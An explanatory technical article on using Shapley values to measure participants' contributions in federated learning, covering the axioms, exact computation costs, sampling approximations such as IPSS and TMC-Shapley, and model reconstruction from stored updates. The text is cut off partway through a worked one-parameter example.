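# Shapley values for measuring participants' contributions in federated learning, and their weaknesses

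## What is a Shapley value, and what does it divide among participants in federated learning?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people or firms that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members can act together. In federated learning, several participants train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Researchers have applied the Shapley value to federated learning since 2019, because hospitals or companies that train a model jointly usually want to know how much each of them contributed. The gain to be divided is the shared model's performance, most often its accuracy on a test set, and each participant's share is its contribution score.

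### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is excellent training data that they may not want on a company's server. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats one round until the model is good enough.

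1. The server selects some participants, or all of them, and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected participant trains that model further on its own data, typically for a few passes.
3. Each sends the server its update, which is the difference between the model it ended with and the model it started from.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each a weight proportional to the size of the participant's dataset, and adds the average to the global model.

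Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, put the last two steps in symbols, which a lighter notation makes easy to read. Let $w$ be the global model at the start of the round, $w_i$ the model that participant $i$ has after local training, and $d_i$ the number of examples it holds. Its update is $u_i = w_i - w$, and with $m$ participants in the round the new global model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{d_1 u_1 + d_2 u_2 + \dots + d_m u_m}{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m}.$$

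Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a useful model if the networks started from the same parameters, which is why the server sends every participant the same model at the start of each round. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each and averaging their parameters. The average was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

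Participants' data can be IID, meaning alike across participants, as if the examples had been dealt out at random. More often they are non-IID, since people type differently, for example. The distinction matters for scoring because participants with IID data differ mainly in how much they have, while in the non-IID case a participant with a small, unusual dataset may supply something that nobody else can.

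Scoring participants also partly undoes a privacy feature of the original design. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store an update once the server had applied it, and they pointed out that updates can be averaged without identifying who sent them. Scoring participants from their updates requires knowing who sent each one, and often requires keeping the updates as well.

### Why a consortium wants scores

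*A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo learning. In cross-device learning, between 100 and 10 billion phones or sensors train a model for a service provider. In cross-silo learning, fewer than 100 organisations train a model for themselves; the survey's industrial examples include MELLODDY in drug discovery and the insurer Swiss Re.

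Money is the most obvious reason to measure participants' contributions, especially in the cross-silo setting. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of insurance companies that train a risk model for reinsurance. The companies, which may be competitors, need to divide the model's future profit in a way they all accept. A company that thinks its share is too small can leave, and *FedRandom* (2026) notes that inadequate recognition weakens the incentive to take part.

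Scores are also useful during training. A server can use them to give more weight to informative updates and less to noisy or hostile ones, which is the motivation for *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026). It can also look for participants whose scores stay low or negative, since these may have mislabelled data or a broken sensor. To find the one hospital with corrupted labels, the server only needs scores that rank it last, but splitting a million euros among participants also requires the sizes of the scores to be right.

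Many schemes pay participants by dataset size, and FedAvg weights their updates the same way. Zeng and colleagues object that accuracy does not rise in proportion to a participant's data, and that many poor examples may not help the model at all. Liu and colleagues point out that if participants report the size and quality of their own data, the scheme also depends on their honesty. Testing each participant's model in isolation avoids the honesty problem but misses overlap. Two participants with nearly the same data would each look valuable, although the group hardly needs both. A good score has to consider each participant together with the others, as the Shapley value does.

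### Coalitions, utility and the formula

Federated learning involves a set $N$ of $n$ participants. A coalition is any subset $S$ of $N$, including the empty set and $N$ itself. A utility function $v$ assigns a number to each coalition. In federated learning, $v(S)$ is usually the test accuracy of the model that the members of $S$ would have trained together without the other participants. The marginal contribution of participant $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not include $i$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins, $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

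A participant has a different marginal contribution for each coalition it might join, so a single score has to be some average of them. Shapley's average is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\bar\Delta_i(0) + \bar\Delta_i(1) + \dots + \bar\Delta_i(n-1)\Big), \qquad \bar\Delta_i(k) = \binom{n-1}{k}^{-1} \sum_{|S| = k,\; i \notin S} \Delta_i(S).$$

The sum on the right runs over the coalitions of $k$ other participants, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{k}$ is the number of these coalitions. Dividing by it gives $\bar\Delta_i(k)$, the average of $i$'s marginal contributions over all coalitions of size $k$, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ possible sizes, from zero to $n-1$. Every size therefore counts equally, even though there are many more medium-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones.

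There is an equivalent form that most people find easier to picture. Suppose the participants join one at a time, in random order, and each receives credit for whatever utility it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is the average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big( v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big),$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of participants ahead of $i$ in the order $\pi$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in just these terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The two forms agree because the members of $S$, and nobody else, stand ahead of $i$ in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, and that fraction equals $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{|S|}\big)$.

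The joining order is used only to calculate an average. It is unrelated to the order in which a server selects participants during training, and that selection order causes separate problems.

### A three-party example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three people, A, B and C, who work on a project worth 100 points. A and B would each achieve 50 points alone, and C only 10. In pairs, A and B achieve 60, A and C 90, and B and C 90. All three together achieve 100. The three can join in six different orders.

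| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

If the participants join in the order C, A, B, then C brings the first 10 points, A raises the total from 10 to 90 and gets credit for 80, and B adds the last 10.

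A alone is worth five times as much as C alone, yet A scores 35 and C scores 30. The scores are close because A and B largely duplicate each other. Each is worth 50 alone, but together they are worth only 60, while C adds 40 points to either of them. A and B could be two hospitals with similar patients, and C a small clinic that treats a disease the hospitals rarely see.

The subset form gives the same value. A adds 50 to the empty coalition, an average of 45 to the one-member coalitions (10 to B alone, 80 to C alone), and 10 to the coalition of B and C. The mean of 50, 45 and 10 is 35.

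This example also helps catch mistakes in the literature, where the formula is often wrong. The subset formula that Liu and colleagues print lacks the factor $1/n$. On their own numbers it would give 105, 105 and 90, which add up to 300 points when the maximum is 100. Their worked table is correct. *DPVS-Shapley* (2024) has an unspecified constant $C$ in place of $1/n$. Neither mistake affects the ranking or anyone's percentage share, so they matter only if someone reads the scores as points of accuracy.

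Using the wrong weights is a more serious error. The algorithm in Wang's *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (2019) takes a plain average over all coalitions, whatever their size. In the example, this gives 37.5, 37.5 and 32.5, which add up to 107.5. Rescaling cannot recover the Shapley value, because the proportions between the parties have changed. Game theorists call this rule the Banzhaf value. Finally, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) counts one retraining for each joining order, which would mean 3,628,800 retrainings for ten participants. But different orders pass through the same coalitions, and ten participants form only 1,024 coalitions, which is still a lot of training runs.

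### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

People choose the Shapley value over other averages because of four properties, which the literature calls axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full group. Strictly, they add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the improvement over having no participants, though many papers set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero. If an untrained model guesses 10% of the test images correctly and the final model gets 90%, the participants have 80 points to share.
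- Symmetry: two participants who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same score. A and B are such a pair.
- Null player: a participant who adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- Additivity: if the utility is the sum of two utilities, each participant's score is the sum of its two scores. With the number of correct answers as the utility, one can score participants on each half of the test set and add the results.

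The null-player condition, $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$, is also misprinted. Wang, Rausch and colleagues, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, both describe it correctly in words but print it as $v(S \cup \{i\}) = 0$, which would mean that participant $i$ reduces the value of any group they join to zero.

Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties. His original paper, *A value for n-person games* (1953), needed just three axioms, because its efficiency axiom also covers null players. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, this axiom requires that if a coalition $T$ accounts for all the utility in the game, its members' scores add up to $v(T)$. Adding a null player to $T$ or removing one doesn't change that total, so a null player's score must be zero.

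The proof splits the utility into synergies. A coalition's synergy is its utility minus the sum of the synergies of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the example, A, B and C have synergies of 50, 50 and 10 on their own. A and B together have a synergy of −40 because they overlap, while A and C have +30, as do B and C. The synergy of all three is −30, which brings the sum to 100.

In a game that consists of a single synergy, say 30 points that appear whenever A and C are both present, B is a null player and gets nothing. A and C are symmetric, and by efficiency they must share the 30 points, so each gets 15. The same reasoning determines how every other piece is split, and by additivity each player's value is the sum of its shares. A gets 50 from its own synergy, −20 from the overlap with B, +15 from the pairing with C and −10 from the group of three, so any rule that satisfies the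 four axioms must give A a total of 35.

The theorem therefore shows only that anyone who accepts the four axioms must accept the Shapley value. Papers on federated learning tend to make a stronger claim. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the value "axiomatically the only 'fair' reward allocation method", which holds only if fairness means these four axioms. A consortium could reasonably reject one of them. Additivity in particular is closer to a bookkeeping convenience, though uncritical readers of the theorem may mistake it for fairness. The paper is right that any other rule must violate at least one axiom, and this includes approximations of the Shapley value.

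The theorem also does not determine the choice of $v$. The axioms govern only how to divide a given utility, so the Shapley value satisfies them even when the test set is badly chosen. For example, if the test images happen to resemble A's data, A will score well.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a single game even when one applies them only to its subgames (the same game with some players left out) and to sums and differences of those. This weakens the objection that the axioms cannot settle a consortium's case because additivity compares different games and a consortium plays only one.

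Shapley noted in 1967 that describing a coalition by a single number assumes that the players measure utility on a common scale and can transfer it freely among themselves, in effect that they have money. Accuracy cannot be transferred in this way. Participants in federated learning typically all receive the same model, and A cannot give five points of accuracy to C. The scores 35, 35 and 30 therefore divide something only if the consortium ties a payment or other reward to them. Zeng and colleagues accordingly treat evaluating contributions and allocating payments as separate parts of an incentive scheme.

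### From gloves to gradients

Shapley's own examples were small economies. In one of them, some traders own a right glove and others a left glove. A pair is worth one dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left glove on the market, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. The left glove's owner gets more because that glove is scarcer, just as C benefits from scarcity in the three-party example.

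The idea of pricing personal data this way is older than its use in machine learning. Wang, Rausch and colleagues trace it to work on marketing surveys and recommendation systems. According to Jia and colleagues, those applications were limited to stylised cases, with utility functions simple enough for the Shapley value to be written as a formula. In 2019, two groups used the training of an actual model as the utility function. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both with pioneering the approach.

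Jia and colleagues were building a data market with a large US hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the market needed a way to divide the payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) named their measure Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?*. They stressed that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. They required symmetry, the null-player property and additivity, but not efficiency, which would have fixed the total. Their formula therefore has an arbitrary constant, which is probably the origin of the stray $C$ in later federated papers.

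Their experiments supported the idea that low values point to bad data. When they checked training examples in order from least to most valuable, they found the mislabelled ones early. When they added noise to 10% of a set of dog and fish photographs, the value of the noisy photographs fell as the noise increased.

The experiment closest to federated learning treated whole institutions as the players. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 health centres that had gathered data for UK Biobank, a large medical database, by how much each helped to predict cancer diagnoses. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's score was clearly negative. Their explanation was that age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the general population, but in the Nottingham data the diagnosed and the healthy did not differ significantly in age. If they are right, a centre can score negatively because its patients differ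 from those in the test set, rather than because its work was careless or dishonest. A consortium should probably find out the reason for a low score before expelling a centre.

Researchers began applying Shapley values to federated learning within months. In May 2019 Wang, at the reinsurer Swiss Re, used them to explain the predictions of a vertical federation, in which the parties hold different information about the same people, as an insurer and an online retailer might. The players were features such as age or education, and all of the partner's hidden features counted as one player. That September, in *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning*, Wang, Dang and Zhou (2019) turned to allocating credit among participants, in what they believed was the first research on the problem. They again used Shapley values for vertical federations. For horizontal ones, where the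 parties hold the same kind of information about different people and FedAvg applies, they used the simpler method of deleting one party's data, retraining the model and measuring how much its predictions changed.

Song, Tong and Wei (2019), in *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning*, applied the Shapley value to horizontal federated learning. According to Zeng and colleagues, their method avoided most of the retraining by reconstructing the coalitions' models from gradients that the server had stored. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (February 2026) reports that the most widely used contribution measures that rely on a test set approximate the Shapley value.

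### Two assumptions that federated learning strains

Wang, Rausch and colleagues identify two assumptions in Shapley's definition that are easy to overlook when one party holds all the data. The first, "combinatorially evaluable utility", is that somebody can measure $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. The second, "symmetric utility", is that $v(S)$ does not depend on the order of the members of $S$. Both are plausible in ordinary centralised training, because the coordinator can train on any part of the data and usually shuffles it first.

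A federated server has no data to train on. It only receives updates from the participants it selects each round, and those participants start from a model that earlier participants have shaped. To find out what A and C would have achieved without B, the server would have to ask A and C to train again from the beginning, and the number of these requests roughly doubles with every additional participant. Wang, Rausch and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value cannot be used in the federated setting. That is surely right for thousands of phones, but it seems too strong for four hospitals. Training all sixteen coalitions would take a lot of work, but a determined consortium could do it.

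More computing does not remove the problem of the order in which participants train. Training procedures often take smaller steps over time, so data that arrive late change the model less than data that arrive early. If the server selects one participant in round 2 and another with identical data in round 90, the two will have different effects. A coalition's utility then depends on the schedule as well as on its members, so $v(S)$ is no longer a single number to put into the formula. The problem mostly disappears when every participant trains in every round, as a small consortium can arrange, but it remains when the server samples a few devices at a time.

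As a remedy, Wang, Rausch and colleagues propose applying the Shapley formula within each round to the participants selected in that round, then adding up the results. A participant scores zero in any round in which the server did not select it. Their version of the symmetry axiom holds round by round, so two participants with identical data can finish with different totals because the server selected them in different rounds.

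## How much does an exact calculation cost, and how far does sampling reduce it?

Calculating exact Shapley values for $n$ participants requires the utilities of all $2^n$ coalitions, and the most faithful way to measure them is to train a separate model for each coalition. Researchers usually treat the result, called the retrained Shapley value, as the ground truth. Ten participants form 1,024 coalitions, and twenty form 1,048,576. The empty coalition needs no training, and the consortium trains the full group's model anyway, so this method requires $2^n - 2$ extra training runs.

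The participants do most of the extra work. Each belongs to half of the coalitions, so in a group of ten, each must take part in 512 training runs instead of one. Suppose the model is 100 megabytes and training lasts 100 rounds, each with one download and one upload. An ordinary run moves 20 gigabytes between the server and each participant, while an exact calculation moves about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues point out that even one training run can be slow when a company has a lot of data, and *DPVS-Shapley* notes that participants earn nothing extra for the evaluation.

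Wei, Tong and colleagues (*Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*, 2025) timed the exact calculation in a simulation on one graphics card. The participants held handwritten digits from different writers and trained a small neural network. Calculating the values took 14 minutes for three participants, 1.8 hours for six and almost 27 hours for ten. A real consortium would probably train much more slowly. If each run took a day and the consortium did them one at a time, five members would need a month for their 30 extra runs, and ten would need almost three years.

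### Why there is no general shortcut

Jia and colleagues note that computing the Shapley value can be #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems that includes counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical constraints. A fast algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P. The usual example is computing Shapley values in weighted voting, where a coalition wins if its members hold a majority of the votes. A player's Shapley value then depends on the number of joining orders in which that player's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

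In other games, Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied a game in which the players are the nodes of a network and a coalition is worth the total weight of the links among its members. The two players joined by a link split its weight equally, so a player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links.

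Exact calculation in federated learning faces a more basic obstacle than #P-completeness. Finding a coalition's utility requires training a model, whereas in a voting game it only requires adding up votes. Every coalition also has some weight in the Shapley formula, so a method that skips even one cannot be exact without prior information about the utilities.

Approximation is promising because the Shapley value weights coalitions very unequally. With ten participants, a ten-point error in the accuracy that a participant achieves alone changes its score by a full point. The same error for one five-member coalition changes the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

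### Permutation sampling and its guarantee

The simplest approximation, permutation sampling, averages over some joining orders (permutations of the participants) instead of all of them.

1. Draw a joining order at random.
2. Train and test a model for the first participant, then for the first two, and so on up to the full group.
3. Credit each participant with the change in utility when it joined.
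4. Repeat with new orders and average each participant's credits.

The expected value of each participant's estimated score is their exact Shapley value. The credits in each order add up to the full group's improvement over having no participants, so the estimated scores satisfy the efficiency axiom however few orders the server draws.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. If the utility has range $r$, a marginal contribution lies between $-r$ and $r$, and after $m$ orders

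$$P\big(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2r^2}\right).$$

To cover all $n$ participants at once, multiply the right-hand side by $n$. Setting the result equal to the acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, gives

$$m = \frac{2r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

orders, with $n$ evaluations each. Some papers give a larger number because they limit a different error. Jia and colleagues bound the Euclidean length of the whole vector of errors, which requires $n$ times as many orders.

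Suppose ten participants want 95% confidence that no score is wrong by more than five points of accuracy, so that $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. The formula requires 4,794 orders, or about 48,000 evaluations, but there are only 1,024 coalitions. Sampling would not be worthwhile even if the server stored its results to avoid training the same coalition twice. Each five-member coalition would appear in the sampled orders about 19 times on average, so the server would almost certainly train all 1,024 models and could then calculate the exact values.

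At these settings, the bound requires fewer evaluations than full enumeration only when there are at least 17 participants. Five points is also a wide margin, since ten participants who share 80 points average eight each. A one-point margin needs 25 times as many orders, which raises the break-even point to 22 participants. If adding a participant never reduces accuracy, the range of marginal contributions halves and a quarter of the orders is enough. Even then, ten participants would need about 12,000 evaluations for the five-point margin.

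A consortium of five to ten members therefore gains nothing from this guarantee. Five members should probably train a model for each of the 32 coalitions if they intend to use the results to divide money. Ten members may well find 1,024 training runs too many, but if they sample, they are relying on their utilities being easier to estimate from samples than the theorem assumes.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a participant's marginal contributions, so it has to allow for a participant who adds the maximum possible value to half of the coalitions and removes it from the other half. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) also gives a bound for when the variance $\sigma^2$ of those contributions is known. Under that bound, $\sigma^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ sampled orders are enough to estimate the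 participant's score to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the standard deviation is ten points, estimating one score to within five points with at least 95% probability requires 80 orders, compared with about 2,950 under Hoeffding's inequality.

However, nobody knows the variance before training the models. In a related criticism, Maleki and colleagues fault an earlier analysis by Castro, Gómez and Tejada for relying on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

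### Truncated sampling

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation for each order by stopping early. Their method, TMC-Shapley (for "truncated Monte Carlo"), first measures the full group's utility, then works through a random order as before. Once the coalition's utility is within a set tolerance of the full group's, every participant who has not yet joined gets zero credit for that order. Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on how much the test score varies across resamples of the test set, since smaller differences are mostly noise.

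Truncation saves a lot of computation when the first few participants already produce a good model, but it introduces a bias that more sampling does not remove. In the three-party example, where A, B and C score 35, 35 and 30, a deliberately crude tolerance of 11 points would stop each order once it reaches 90. A and B would score 31.7 each and C would still score 30, which leaves 6.7 points undistributed.

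Ghorbani and Zou tested the size of this bias experimentally but did not prove a bound on it. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 data points, their estimates had a correlation of 98.4% to 99.5% with the exact values. This is good evidence that the estimates preserve the ranking, but the correlation could be just as high if all the scores were somewhat too low. In a harsher test, they evaluated only the first quarter of each order, and the rank correlation with untruncated estimates was still around 0.8.

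The players in these tests were single data points, and truncation may work less well when each player is a whole participant. Liu and colleagues compared methods on ten participants who held images of handwritten digits. TMC-Shapley slowed down when the participants held mostly different digits, presumably because participants added late still improved the model. When some participants had noisy images, it took about as long as the exact calculation.

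### Group testing

In permutation sampling, each trained model helps score at most two participants, the one who just joined and the one who joins next. To make every model help score every participant, Jia and colleagues borrowed from group testing, a technique for finding defective items by testing them in batches.

1. Draw a coalition size $k$ between 1 and $n-1$, with probability proportional to $\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{n-k}$. This favours very small and very large coalitions.
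2. Draw a random coalition of that size, then train and test its model.
3. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, add the utility if the coalition contains only $i$, subtract it if the coalition contains only $j$, and otherwise ignore it. The average, times a constant, estimates $\phi_i - \phi_j$.
4. Find scores that fit all the estimated differences and add up to the full group's utility.

*A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) simplifies the last two steps by adding an imaginary participant who contributes nothing. The imaginary participant's score is zero, so the difference between a real participant's score and the imaginary one's is the real participant's score. The paper also tightens the guarantee. The table applies its bound and Hoeffding's to the same target as before, a 95% chance that every score is within five points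 of its exact value.

| Participants | All coalitions | Permutation sampling | Group testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 21,000 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48,000 | 55,000 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 83,000 | 67,000 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 89,000 | 68,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 107,000 | 73,000 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 664,000 | 128,000 |

Group testing has the better guarantee for a hundred participants, but it requires less computation than enumeration only when there are at least 17. Wang, Rausch and colleagues also recommend it only for large groups.

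In practice, even that advantage is doubtful. Wang and Jia report that several studies, including their own, found no observable improvement over permutation sampling. One reason is that testing a coalition gives no information about the difference between two participants if the coalition contains both or neither. Only about a third of the tests are informative about a given pair when there are ten participants, and about a fifth when there are a hundred. Permutation sampling also compares coalitions that differ by a single member, which makes its estimates less noisy in small groups.

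*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) also avoids comparing neighbouring coalitions. It separately estimates the average utility of coalitions that include a participant and of those that don't, then subtracts the second from the first. The probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of evaluations, but for ten participants and the same target, the bound still requires roughly 100,000 evaluations.

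### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling estimates a participant's average marginal contribution separately for each coalition size, or stratum, and then averages those estimates. It helps when marginal contributions differ more between sizes than within a size. This is typical when contributions are measured by accuracy, since the first participant to join usually adds far more than the ninth. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses the same strata to value individual data points.

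The main decision is how many samples to take from each stratum. Maleki and colleagues consider games in which a coalition's utility lies between two fixed multiples of its size. In these games, the possible range of marginal contributions grows with coalition size, so they take more samples from larger coalitions, in proportion to $(k+1)^{2/3}$ for coalitions of $k$ other players.

The published error bound is too small by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$, because the last step of the proof replaces $\big(\sum_k (k+1)^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}$ with $\sum_k (k+1)$, which is smaller. For two players, the values are 4.16 and 3. But sampling in proportion to $k+1$ and applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the samples together still gives an error bound about half that of simple random sampling, so the same precision takes about a quarter of the samples.

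Their assumption does not suit federated learning very well, because accuracy cannot keep growing in proportion to the number of participants and usually levels off early. Most of the sampling should therefore go to small coalitions, which is the opposite of their plan.

In an experiment with ten participants, Wei and colleagues ignored all coalitions of more than two members and still came within 1% of the exact values. Their algorithm, importance-pruned stratified sampling (IPSS), evaluates a fixed budget of coalitions. It includes all coalitions up to the largest size that fits into the budget, then uses the rest of the budget for a sample of the next size, in which every participant appears equally often. It leaves out all larger coalitions. With ten participants and a budget of 32, it evaluates the empty coalition, the ten single participants and about 20 of the 45 pairs.

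### How well the samplers do in practice

With this budget of 32, IPSS had a relative error of 2% on the handwritten digits and took nine and a half minutes instead of 27 hours. TMC-Shapley had an error of 82% and group testing 85%. The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the vector of true scores, so giving every participant a score of zero would produce an error of 100%.

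The comparison is a rather hard test for the older methods. Adding ten participants one at a time in a given order requires evaluating ten coalitions, so 32 evaluations cover only about three orders. At most three participants therefore come first in an order, and whoever comes first gets most of the credit.

With a larger budget, IPSS brought the error below 1% using fewer than 100 of the 1,024 coalitions. A competing sampler, which compares each coalition with all the participants outside it, needed more than 200 to reach that level reliably. In these experiments, sampling reduced the number of models by a factor of five to ten or more, even though the worst-case bounds do not guarantee any reduction for groups of this size.

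IPSS did less well in other tests. On census-style tabular data, again with ten participants and 32 coalitions, its error was 8% with a neural network and 12% with a decision-tree model. On the digit data, with six participants and eight coalitions, its error was 2% for one type of network and 49% for another. The exact calculation for the second network took less than two hours, so six participants would have had little reason to accept a 49% error.

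Wei and colleagues prove that the relative error of IPSS shrinks as participants have more data, but only for linear regression with equally large datasets from the same distribution. All participants then have the same expected score, so the consortium could simply divide the reward equally.

Pruning is riskier when participants complement one another. If the full coalition is left out in the three-party example, A and B score 31.7 each and C scores 16.7. C's share of the total falls from 30% to 21%, because much of its value lies in what it adds to A and B together. Wei and colleagues also tested participants who held mostly different digits, and IPSS was still the most accurate method. But a small clinic with rare cases should probably object to a rule that ignores large coalitions. A consortium could address the objection by also training the $n$ coalitions that lack one member, which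 adds ten runs for ten members and would reveal any participant whose data the others cannot replace.

Pruned scores also do not add up to the total. In a worked example with four participants, Wei and colleagues estimate the first participant's score at 0.22, when the exact value is 0.26, and the four estimates add up to 0.77 instead of 0.85.

For larger groups, nobody can check the estimates against exact values. Wei and colleagues tested their method, IPSS, with up to 100 participants, giving some no data and others duplicate datasets. They checked whether participants with no data scored near zero and whether those with the same data scored alike. IPSS did best on both checks. These tests are useful, but a method could pass both and still give badly wrong estimates for the other participants.

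### Cheaper tests instead of fewer coalitions

Each evaluation consists of training a model and testing it. Training normally takes longer, but when a server estimates the coalitions' models from stored updates instead of retraining them, testing takes most of the time, about 98.5% in Liu and colleagues' findings.

*DPVS-Shapley* (for "dynamic pruning validation set") speeds up the testing. After a warm-up period, the server labels a test example as easy if recent models have all classified it correctly. It then skips most of the easy examples and counts them as correct. Because a model can get worse on examples it used to classify correctly, the server keeps returning some of them to the test set. One version is more likely to choose those the model was less confident about.

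The experiments used five participants and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the server refreshed the selection after every test, the calculation took 6% to 13% less time, and no participant's share moved by more than 1.6 percentage points. A more aggressive version refreshes the selection less often and keeps fewer easy examples. It saved 24% to 34%, but when participants had different kinds of data, one participant's share moved by 20 points. The paper presents this as a way to reward participants who help with difficult examples. That may be a legitimate goal, but it changes the utility function, so the result no longer approximates the original scores. Each additional participant doubles the number of coalitions, which outweighs even the larger saving.

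Any shortcut that changes the measured utilities also limits how accurate sampling can be. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses permutation sampling to score pieces of context instead of participants, proves an error bound with two parts. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality and shrinks as the number of sampled orders grows. The second is twice the largest error in any coalition's utility and does not depend on the number of orders. If a server's estimates of the coalitions' accuracies can be wrong by three points, the scores can be wrong by six.

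## Can stored updates replace retraining?

In ordinary federated learning, the server receives every participant's update. If it keeps these updates, it can estimate a coalition's model by adding up only its members' updates. The participants do no extra training, so a consortium can have scores even if it would never agree to a thousand training runs. However, the rebuilt models are not quite the ones the coalitions would have trained. The method also doesn't work with secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing each participant's update.

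### How a server rebuilds a model

Liu and colleagues estimate the model of a coalition $S$ as

$$w_S = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{d_i}{d_S}\, u_i,$$

where $w$ is the global model at the start of the round, $u_i$ is participant $i$'s update, $d_i$ is the size of its dataset and $d_S$ is the total for the coalition. This is the FedAvg formula applied to the members of $S$ only. If A has 600 examples and C has 200, their rebuilt sub-model is the global model plus three quarters of A's update and one quarter of C's.

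Within a single round, the calculation is exact, apart from random choices during training. Participants train separately from the same starting model, so A would have sent the same update if B had not existed. From the second round on, the calculation is no longer exact, because A starts from a model that B has helped to shape. In a real training run without B, A would have started from a different model and sent a different update. Leaving out B's stored updates therefore does not remove B's influence on the other participants' updates.

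In 2019, Song and colleagues proposed two ways of using stored updates. In the one-round method, the server waits until training has finished, adds up each coalition's updates from all rounds, and applies the Shapley formula once to the resulting models. In the multi-round method, the server applies the formula in every round to sub-models rebuilt from that round's global model, then adds up each participant's scores.

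The one-round method takes much less computation. With ten participants and 100 rounds of training, it requires testing 1,024 models, while the multi-round method requires testing 102,400. If each test takes one second, that is 17 minutes compared with 28 hours. Storage is a smaller problem. If everyone takes part in every round, the one-round method needs only a running total of each participant's updates, and the multi-round method can discard the updates after each round.

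### How the errors build up

A model with a single parameter shows what can go wrong. Suppose the value 4 best fits A's data and 8 best fits B's, their datasets are equally large, and 5 would be perfect on the test set. A model's utility is minus its squared distance from 5. Training starts at 0, and in each round both participants move the shared parameter halfway towards their own best value. Averaging their updates brings the shared model to 3 after one round, 4.5 after two, and eventually 6.

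| Rounds of training | Retrained scores (A, B) | One-round scores (A, B) | Multi-round scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5, 14.5 | 6.5, 14.5 | 6.5, 14.5 |
| 10 | 16, 8 | 32, −8 | 20, 4 |
| 20 | 16, 8 | 52, −28 | 40, −16 |

After one round the methods agree, and B scores higher because its first step is longer. With more training, A overtakes B because A's best value is closer to 5. Retraining gives A a score of 16 and B a score of 8, and these scores hardly change after the tenth round.

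The one-round scores go wrong because A's update pulls the shared model from 6 back towards 4 in every round, adding about −1 to A's total each time. If A had trained alone, it would have stopped at 4, but the server adds up these updates and estimates that A's own model would be at −4 after ten rounds and −14 after twenty. The estimate for B's model keeps moving further in the opposite direction.

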